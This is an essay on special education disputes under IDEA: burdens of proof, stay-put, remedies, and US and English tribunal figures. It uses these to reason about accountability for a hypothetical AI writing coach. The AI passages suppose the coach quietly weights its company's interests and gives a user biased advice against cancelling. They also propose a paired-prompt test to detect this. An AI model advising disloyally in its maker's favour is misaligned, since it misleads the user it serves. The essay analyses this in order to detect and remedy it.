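Pasachoff (2011), in *Special Education, Poverty, and the Limits of Private Enforcement*, argues that this inequality results from the law's design. IDEA relies on each family to enforce its own child's rights by bargaining privately over an individual plan whose content is largely up to the school, so wealthier families will tend to get more from the same statute. Pasachoff proposes that government do more of the enforcement or change the features that give wealthier families the advantage. Raj (2022), in *Rights to Nowhere*, likewise argues that privately enforced rights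 have done little for students with disabilities in underfunded, high-poverty schools.

### One complaint, many children

Defenders of private enforcement reply that a determined family often helps children whose parents never complained. If a district has to hire a reading specialist for one child, the specialist can teach other children too.

When this is true, families will complain too rarely. Suppose winning is worth $6,000 to a family, its chance of winning is 40 percent, and the dispute costs $3,000 in fees and lost wages. The expected gain is $2,400, so the family stays home. If a win would also bring ten other children help worth $6,000 each, the expected gain to all 11 families is

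$$0.4 \times 11 \times \$6{,}000 = \$26{,}400$$

That is almost nine times the cost, but no single family has enough reason to pay it.

The best evidence for the reply comes from lawsuits that set rules for everybody. The cases from Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia shaped the 1975 statute, and the Winkelmans' suit let parents across the country into federal court without a lawyer. (A Los Angeles lawyer argued their case in the Supreme Court for free, so even this victory for parents without lawyers needed one.)

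Ordinary disputes provide much weaker evidence. In 2016–17, hearing officers decided 11 percent of the 18,490 hearing requests, or about 2,000. Most of the others ended in a withdrawal, a dismissal or an agreement, and mediation is confidential, so the next family may never learn what the district conceded. Even if a decision about Owen's reading group is public, it concerns his needs, and the district can say that another child's are different. A costly settlement could also leave less money for everyone else. GAO counted disputes, so its data don't measure what happened to other children in the same school.

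Complaints to the state are better suited to helping a group. Anyone may file one, including an organization from another state, and it may cover many children. If the state finds a violation, it must make sure the district corrects it. Over the years GAO studied, about two thirds of these complaints led to a report, and two thirds of the reports found a violation. At those rates, the 5,239 complaints in 2016–17 would have produced about 2,300 findings of a violation. That is more than the number of hearing decisions, even though there were less than a third as many state complaints as hearing requests.

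### Who could speak for an AI user

No law gives Marta an advocate when her coach works badly for her. An advocate could take several forms, and it is useful to compare them by the three things an advocate needs. This comparison is an inference from special education.

| Candidate | Knows the rules | Knows Marta | Ready to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta herself | Rarely reads the terms | Best of all, with blind spots | When she notices a problem and has time |
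| A relative, colleague or other human representative | Varies | Often well | Varies |
| A consumer organization | Yes | No | Yes, for problems that many users share |
| A separate AI agent | Probably | From whatever data she gives it | As often as its settings allow |

Most adult users should speak for themselves first, since nobody else has authority over their goals. But a user can't see what the coach tells other people. If it gives finished paragraphs to everyone who says they want to learn, Marta sees only her own paragraph and may blame herself. A consumer organization could open a hundred test accounts and find the pattern in a day. Its complaint would resemble those that organizations file with a state on behalf of many children.

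The surrogate parent rule suggests that an employee or contractor of the company that provides the system shouldn't represent users who can't speak for themselves.

A separate AI agent could read the terms of service for Marta, keep a record of her unaided reports and write to the company when the reports stop improving, which is work few people can afford to pay a lawyer to do. That might reduce the inequality GAO found, because using an agent doesn't require time off work. It might also favor people who are already confident, as the ASSIST class seems to have done, because Marta still has to decide to use the agent and persist after a refusal. And if complaining takes no effort, companies will receive far more complaints, many of them weak. Scalia had the same worry, on a much smaller scale, about lawsuits without lawyers.

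### What a duty of loyalty would require

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is legally required to put another person's interests ahead of their own within their relationship. A duty of loyalty forbids the fiduciary to profit at that person's expense, and a duty of care requires them to do the job competently. In a 2016 article, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies holding people's personal data should owe those people duties of this kind. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit from what harms users.

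AI agents make the question more pressing because they take actions as well as store data. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law and economics of human agents to AI agents. Like human agents, AI agents have information their users lack, have discretion, and may not be loyal. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work as well on systems that act very fast and at great scale. Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab have a joint project, Loyal Agents, to build agents that act in the consumer's interest.

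Disloyalty can be hard to notice. Suppose a system chooses advice by adding up the value to the user, $u$, and the value to the company, $c$, with a weight $\lambda$ on the company:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,u + \lambda\,c$$

In June, Marta asks whether to keep paying for the coach. Suppose keeping it is worth 4 to her and 5 to the company, while canceling and practicing alone is worth 6 to her and −3 to the company. If the system gives the company's interests a weight of λ and hers a weight of 1 − λ, keeping the coach scores 4 + λ and canceling scores 6 − 9λ. The system therefore recommends canceling, the better choice for her, only if λ is below 0.2. When she asks about a comma, she and the company want the same thing, so the system gives the same answer at every value of λ, and months of good advice about commas are no evidence that λ is low.

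A tester has to look at cases where the user's interests conflict with those of the coach's company. She could describe the same user and the same disappointing results in 200 pairs of prompts, naming the coach's own company in one prompt of each pair and a rival in the other, and ask each time whether the user should cancel. If the advice differs in 60 pairs and favors the coach's own company in 45 of them, that is almost four standard deviations above the 30 expected by chance.

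### Speaking against the company that built it

A company can train its system to give advice that costs the company money. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a partial example. Under it, businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does but can't turn it against users' basic interests, and Claude is meant to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Claude is also meant to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people, apart from considering the harm its own conduct could do to the company.

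Such a policy is worth having, and a coach that follows it would tell Marta to cancel. But it resembles a school district telling its teachers to be frank with parents. Many would be, and parents would learn a lot from them, though the district would still employ the teachers. In the Deals' case, staff told the parents about a decision that the staff apparently had no power to change. The company behind a model similarly writes the policy, trains the model on it, grades the result and can revise all three. A user who gets biased advice can't tell whether the policy failed or the company changed it.

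A company's own system can be an honest adviser, but it shouldn't be the user's only advocate. An outside agent is more independent, provided somebody checks who pays for it. If it earns a commission when Marta switches to a rival coach, it has a conflict of interest too. It may also run on the same underlying model as the coach and miss the same problems. And it needs Marta's records, which the company could refuse to share or share in a form the agent can't use.

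The trained mothers had to keep working with the schools they had challenged, and Marta could face a similar difficulty. Her coach won't resent a complaint, but the company can close her account or block her agent. It doesn't have a school district's legal duties, so it may owe her little more than a refund. Even if her agent writes an excellent complaint and attaches her scores, it might reach only the company's support chatbot.

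## Disputes, burdens of proof and remedies

Parents who can't resolve an objection with their school district can take it outside the district. As CSBA's *Data shows trends related to special education dispute resolutions* explains, IDEA requires every state that accepts its grants to offer written state complaints, mediation, due process complaints and resolution meetings, where the two sides try to settle before a hearing. Whoever loses the hearing can go to court.

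### Owen's second plan

At his December review, Owen reads 79 words a minute against a target of 85. Suppose the district calls this close enough and offers two reading sessions a week instead of his current five. His mother thinks he will fall behind again. She has also learned that the reading group didn't meet for six weeks in the fall, while his teacher was on leave.

She objects at the meeting. If the district still wants to cut the sessions, it has to tell her in writing what it proposes, why, and which tests or records it relied on. She then has several options:

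| Route | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Another IEP meeting | The team | No fixed limit |
| Mediation | Owen's mother and the district, with a mediator's help | No fixed limit |
| State complaint | The state education agency | 60 days, with some extensions |
| Due process hearing | An independent hearing officer | Usually 30 days to settle and 45 to decide, with extensions |
| Court | A judge | Usually 90 days to sue, and no limit on the decision |

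Mediation is the least hostile of the formal routes. Both sides have to agree to it, and the mediator can't impose an outcome. Agreement rates stayed high in 2023–24, according to K-12 Dive, but the most bitter disputes may never reach a mediator because one side refuses to take part.

The six missed weeks suit a state complaint, because an investigator can confirm them from the teacher's log. Whether two sessions are enough is a matter of judgment, and a hearing lets each side question the other's witnesses about it. If his mother requests a hearing in December, she may not get a decision until March, even without extensions.

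### Where Owen waits and who has to prove it

Under IDEA's "stay-put" rule, once someone has requested a hearing, the child remains in the current placement until the case ends, unless the parents and the school agree on something else. Owen, for example, would normally keep his five sessions. Without the rule, a district could win many disputes simply by acting first, since a child who has lost a service for three months may never get those months back. In *Honig v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to read an exception into the rule for students whom a school considers dangerous. Congress later let schools move a student for up to 45 school days over weapons, drugs or serious injuries.

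The rule keeps a child's current services in place during a dispute, whether or not they are adequate. If Owen's mother were asking for a sixth session, he would continue to get five until the dispute was resolved. A state complaint alone doesn't trigger the rule, so she may need to request a hearing even if she would prefer an investigation.

A hearing officer also needs a way to decide when the evidence is evenly balanced. This problem arose in the case of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities whose parents wanted smaller classes and more intensive help. The administrative judge first put the burden of proof on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

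In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the Supreme Court placed the burden of proof on the party seeking relief, which is usually the parents. Justice O'Connor reasoned that parents can see the school's records and, if they disagree with its evaluation, can seek an independent one at public expense. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the district wrote the plan and is better placed to defend it. O'Connor expected the evidence to be evenly balanced in few cases. She was probably right, but the burden also affects who has to find witnesses and prepare the case, even when the evidence favors one side. New York and New Jersey have since put most of the burden on districts by state law.

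### Paying for school now and arguing later

Stay-put is little help to parents when the current placement is the problem. They can move the child to a private school, but a final ruling may come years later. In a 1985 case from Burlington, Massachusetts, the Supreme Court called the review process "ponderous" and held that a court may order the district to repay the tuition. The parents have to show that the public plan was inadequate and the private school suitable, or they bear the cost themselves. Even if they win, a court may reduce the award if they acted unreasonably. Endrew's parents relied on this rule when they asked their district to repay his tuition.

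Shannon Carter's case extended the rule on repaying private school tuition in 1993. Her South Carolina district had set goals of four months' progress in reading and mathematics over a school year. The goals were measurable, but a child who met them would have fallen further behind. Her parents chose a private school that wasn't on the state's approved list, and her reading comprehension rose by three grade levels in three years. The Supreme Court held unanimously that her parents could be repaid even though the school wasn't approved. Requiring approval would have let a district that had failed a child also limit the parents to schools on a state-controlled list. The rule still works best for families who can pay a year's tuition in advance.

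### Making up lost teaching

For a family that couldn't pay, the usual remedy is compensatory education, extra services to make up for what the school failed to provide. In *Reid v. District of Columbia* (2005), the schools had failed Mathew Reid, a boy with severe learning disabilities, for about four and a half years. A hearing officer awarded him 810 hours of tutoring, one for each school day in that period. His family wanted courts to presume that a student is owed an hour of extra services for every hour of missed instruction.

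The federal appeals court rejected both calculations. It held that an award should aim to provide the benefits the child would probably have received from proper services. One student may need a short, intensive course, and another may need more hours than he lost.

Owen's group missed 30 sessions of 40 minutes, or 20 hours. He had been gaining about a word a week, so he lost roughly six words of progress. If individual tutoring teaches him twice as fast as the group, ten hours would make this up. If he also forgot things during the gap, he might need more than 20 hours. The hearing officer can't confirm the six-word loss from his scores, because a single timing can be off by that much. An estimate based on his earlier growth is still a better guide than counting hours, but it requires somebody who can explain reading growth to the hearing officer.

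### Who pays the expert

That person is often an expert witness. Parents who win can recover their lawyer's fees. In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), a couple who had won private tuition for their son asked for $29,350 for the educational consultant who helped them. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against them. The majority thought a law that mentions only "reasonable attorneys' fees" hadn't given states clear notice that taking the federal money might mean paying experts' fees too. The dissenters pointed to a congressional report that said attorneys' fees would include experts' fees.

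*Arlington* matters most in combination with *Schaffer*, because parents generally have to prove that a plan is inadequate and pay for much of the proof themselves. If an expert charges Owen's mother $5,000 and the make-up teaching is worth $3,000, she ends up $2,000 worse off even if she wins. The district can call its school psychologist, who is already on salary. A free independent evaluation reduces the parents' disadvantage, but it doesn't necessarily cover the evaluator's time at a hearing.

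### What the American figures show

People filed 9,927 state complaints about special education in 2023–24. K-12 Dive reports that this was 22 percent more than the year before and 79 percent above the average of the previous ten years. The figures come from CADRE, a federally funded center on special education disputes, and were the newest in its *National & State DR Data Dashboard* as of July 2026.

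Growth in special education explains only part of the rise in complaints. Complaints have nearly doubled since 2016–17, while the number of children in special education has grown by roughly a fifth. Marcie Lipsitt, a Michigan advocate, told K-12 Dive that she files more state complaints because the Education Department's civil rights office is "basically closed for business". The Trump administration cut that office in 2025, too late to affect the 2023–24 count, although the office already had a backlog. States are also resolving complaints more slowly. They resolved 81 percent within 60 days, down from a ten-year average of 92 percent.

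New York accounted for 68 percent of due process complaints in the whole country. Its results are just as unusual, as Zirkel and Holben (2023), in *The Outcomes of Fully Adjudicated Impartial Hearings under the IDEA*, showed with a sample of 250 hearing decisions from 2013 to 2018. They weighted the sample to represent the country:

| Outcome | New York | Everywhere else | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
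| Completely for the parent | 84% | 26% | 67% |
| Mixed | 5% | 26% | 11% |
| Completely for the district | 12% | 48% | 22% |

The last column doesn't describe New York or anywhere else. The New York percentages come from only 43 decisions, so the true share that parents win could easily be ten points higher or lower, but that wouldn't close the gap with the other states.

Almost all of New York's decisions come from New York City, where many hearings settle who pays for a service rather than whether a plan is good. A parent there may win even when the plan is sensible, because nobody provided the services it called for. The city gives some families vouchers for services it can't supply, but few providers accept the voucher rates. State law also gives disabled children in private schools unusually broad rights. Zirkel and Holben cite a city report that spending on hearing claims rose from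 $33 million in 2012 to $372 million in 2022.

### England's 99 percent

The English counterpart of an IEP is an Education, Health and Care (EHC) plan, which a local council writes for a child or young person up to age 25. Families can appeal to a national tribunal if the council refuses an assessment or they disagree with the plan. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2025) shows 25,000 appeals in the 2024/25 school year, 18 percent more than the year before. There were 7,000 in 2018/19, according to Browne Jacobson's *SEND tribunal data released*. The tribunal decided about 14,000 appeals in 2024/25, and families won 99 percent of them.

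That percentage depends on the definition of winning. The tribunal counts an appeal as a win if the family succeeds on most of the points in dispute, such as two sections of a plan out of three. The school may be the point they care about most. Officials analyzed 730 decisions about which school a plan should name:

| School the tribunal named | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| The one the parents wanted | 31% |
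| One that the parents and the council agreed on at the hearing | 24% |
| The one the council wanted | 13% |
| Neither side's choice | 10% |
| Unclear from the records | 23% |

Councils therefore got the school they wanted in at least 13 percent of these decisions, even though they lost nearly every appeal under the official definition. The parents' win rate in the American sample outside New York similarly ranges from 26 to 52 percent, depending on how one counts mixed results.

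Councils also concede some cases. Suffolk County Council's *26892 EHC needs assessments* has separate categories for appeals the council decides not to oppose and orders both sides agree on before the hearing. If a council concedes its weakest cases, it should expect to win the rest, which makes the 99 percent look worse for councils. But a council may refuse help without expecting to win. If it refuses 100 requests that would each cost £10,000 and only five families appeal, it could lose all five and still save £950,000, less legal costs.

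As with American win rates, even an accurate 99 percent win rate wouldn't show how good the other plans are. About 15,000 of the appeals, or 61 percent, concerned the content of a plan. England had about 639,000 plans in January 2025, so families appealed against the content of roughly 2.4 percent of them. Even if the tribunal found every one of those plans inadequate, nearly all of the others could be excellent or just as bad.

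The choice of denominator can also hide a change. England used to report appeals per 10,000 schoolchildren. BERA's *The English SEND tribunal appeal rate* describes how officials switched to reporting appeals as a share of the decisions that families could have appealed. If councils make three times as many of these decisions and families bring three times as many appeals, the new rate stays the same.

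The government proposed a larger change in a white paper in February 2026. Schools would write individual support plans for children with special needs, and EHC plans would be only for the most complex cases. The tribunal decided the 2024/25 appeals before any of these reforms, so those appeals can't be used to judge whether the reforms work. Future counts may also be misleading, because if fewer children qualify for an EHC plan, there will probably be fewer appeals over the content of plans, whether or not children get better support.

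### Federal oversight moves to the health department

U.S. states report their dispute figures to the federal special education office, which also checks whether states meet their deadlines. On June 16, 2026, the Education Department announced that it would move this office to a disability agency inside the Department of Health and Human Services and its civil rights office to the Justice Department, as Lieberman (2026) reported in *Education Department Moves Special Ed. and Civil Rights to Other Agencies*.

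Only Congress can close the Education Department, so the administration is using agreements between agencies. Other departments run Education's programs under these agreements, while Education keeps ultimate control, according to The Daily Record (2026). Education is still handling special education grants for the 2026 fiscal year. The routes for resolving disputes have not changed.

Supporters say the move will reduce bureaucracy and bring special education closer to Medicaid and Head Start, two HHS programs that serve some of the same families. Education Secretary Linda McMahon denies that HHS will treat disability as a medical condition, saying that IDEA remains an education law.

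Critics fear it will, and many also object to splitting up related work. Most other school programs are going to the Labor Department, so states will have to deal with three federal departments instead of one. Katy Neas, who once led the special education office and now heads The Arc, a disability organization, argues in its *Moving Special Education and Civil Rights Out of Education Department* that a student who is denied services needs a single federal system in which the whole problem is visible. Some lawyers think the transfers are illegal.

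The worry about disruption has better evidence behind it than the worry about a medical approach, which is speculative so far. Lieberman (2026) noted in *Special Ed. and Civil Rights* that an earlier transfer of career education funds to the Labor Department's payment system caused major delays for some states. Coordination with Medicaid could be a benefit, but adding a department seems unlikely to reduce bureaucracy.

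On July 30, a Senate committee voted 13–9 for a bipartisan bill to block the transfer, according to Raw Story's *GOP rebukes Trump's warpath to dismantle agency conservatives hate* (2026). The bill still needed a full Senate vote. Heckman (2026) reported in *Education reorganization faces bipartisan pushback, as lawmakers push to disclose price tag* that a department spokesperson called it "downright malpractice" to reject the reorganization before it could show results.

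The move went ahead anyway. *Special education head at Education Department abruptly resigns* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Kelly Rogers, the office's acting head, resigned on September 9, less than a day before much of the staff were due to move. Staff reportedly began moving that week, and Lord (2026), in *Turmoil in federal special education agency hits at a bad time*, could not find out who would lead them. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so a bill like this one has better prospects next year, but the president could veto it.

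Before she left, Rogers told K-12 Dive that success in three years would mean higher graduation rates, better academic results and stronger preparation for adult life. These are sensible aims, but the transfer affects every state at once, so there will be no comparison group to show whether it caused a rise or fall in graduation rates.

### What Marta can do about a wrong objective

Suppose Marta opens her coach's settings and finds the stored note "prefers finished paragraphs", though she had asked for these only on nights when she was tired. She can give the next finished paragraph a thumbs-down, look for a teaching mode, delete the note or complain to the company, but she has no state agency to write to.

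Each of these may do less than she expects. The company can't tell from a thumbs-down whether she disliked the wording or wanted to write the paragraph herself. Deleting the note changes what the coach reads before it answers, but if the company has also trained an adapter on her past choices, the adapter will still make finished paragraphs more likely.

Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky tested controls like these on YouTube for Mozilla, in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). They used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback or, in the control group, none. Compared with the control group, the feedback prevented this share of similar unwanted recommendations:

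| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

These results are four years old and concern videos, so they don't show how well an AI coach's controls work. But the method would work well for testing them. A company could record users' corrections, delay acting on them for a small group of volunteers, and measure how much difference the corrections make.

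A complaint to the company also lacks most of what makes a hearing useful:

| Feature | Owen's mother | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The district explains its refusal in writing | The coach may generate an explanation, which need not match what caused its behavior |
| Records | She can see his test results and progress data | She can usually see her chats and stored notes, but not the learned weights |
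| Neutral decider | The hearing officer can't be a district employee | The company judges its own product |
| Remedy | Services, make-up teaching or tuition | Perhaps a refund or a deleted note |

European law provides some of these features for other disputes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for a copy of their personal data. They can also contest certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan, and have a human review them. A coach's choice of feedback probably doesn't qualify. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post and to offer an internal complaint process. Users can then go to a certified outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

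Even a neutral decider would need a standard to apply. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban point out in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that a right to contest may only establish a procedure, or may also define what counts as a wrong decision. IDEA does both, since parents can use its procedures to argue that a plan doesn't offer appropriate progress. No comparable standard defines what Marta's coach owes her. If the company had accepted her June objective in writing, a decider could at least compare the coach's behavior with it.

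An appeal form alone may not satisfy people either. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested several appeal designs by asking people to contest a social media platform's decision to suspend an account. None made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Participants often objected to the platform's goals or to automation, as well as to the decision. Marta's complaint is of this kind. The coach may be following its stored objective perfectly, so a form that asks only whether it made a mistake would not address her complaint.

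### Borrowing the four rules

The stay-put rule would be useful when a company changes a product. If an update replaced the coach's questions with finished paragraphs, Marta could keep the old behavior while the company looked into her complaint. If the objective had been wrong from the start, keeping the old behavior wouldn't help, so the coach should follow her most recent explicit instruction until the complaint is resolved. Old versions cost money to run and may have security flaws, so a company could reasonably keep them available for only a few weeks.

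The company has the logs and designed the coach, which is a good reason to make it prove its case. The standard of proof also matters. Suppose adequate progress means a gain of two checklist items, and Marta's average over three reports rises by three. Chance variation between reports gives that gain a standard error of about 1.2 items. If any gain was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 79 percent chance that her true gain was at least two. If the decider asks only what is more likely than not, the company wins whoever has the burden. If the decider demands 95 percent certainty, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden loses.

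Tuition reimbursement is the hardest rule to transfer because it depends on the district's legal duty to educate the child. If Marta hired a writing tutor and billed the company, the company could reply that it had never promised she would learn. It could choose to make that promise and agree to reimburse her up to the price of her subscription.

A refund would return her money but wouldn't teach her to write. Following *Reid*, the company would ask where she would be if the coach had followed her goal since January. It might offer her two months of individual lessons and retrain or delete the adapter. Six more months of the same coaching for free would resemble the hour-for-hour award that the court rejected.

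### When a dispute is worth its cost

Disputes over special education can be slow, expensive and unpleasant. New York City had a backlog of 11,000 hearing cases in November 2021, and England's tribunal had 15,000 open appeals in September 2025. A child can lose much of a school year while waiting. Owen's mother and his teacher may have to testify against each other and discuss his homework on the same day.

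Much of the $372 million that New York City spent on claims paid for the remedy itself, teaching and tuition that the children might have needed anyway. The waste is in the legal work, the waiting and the services that cost more because a family had to buy them in a hurry. But a dispute can also uncover a mistake that everyone responsible for the plan had missed or ignored. Shannon Carter's goal of four months' progress and Endrew's repeated goals would not have changed if their parents had trusted the district.

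A full hearing makes no sense for an AI coach that costs $20 a month. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a more suitable model. It is free for consumers, financial firms pay for it, and its decisions bind the firm if the consumer accepts them. A similar body for AI products could investigate complaints about the same update together, though companies would have to agree to it or be required to by law.

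Disputes that are easy to file can reveal many errors. In the first half of 2021, YouTube's automated copyright system made more than 700 million claims against videos, according to the company's first copyright transparency report. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them and won 60 percent of those disputes, or about 2.2 million. But if just one in 100 of the undisputed claims was wrong, those errors would outnumber the ones that disputes revealed by about three to one.

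The company behind the coach could look for such errors without waiting for complaints. It could randomly pick 500 users who said they wanted to learn and never complained, ask their permission, and have an outside reviewer check whether the coach's stored objective matches what each user wants. If 50 of the objectives were wrong, the error rate among all such users would probably be between 7 and 13 percent. Among 100,000 such users, roughly 10,000 would have wrong objectives that nobody had disputed.
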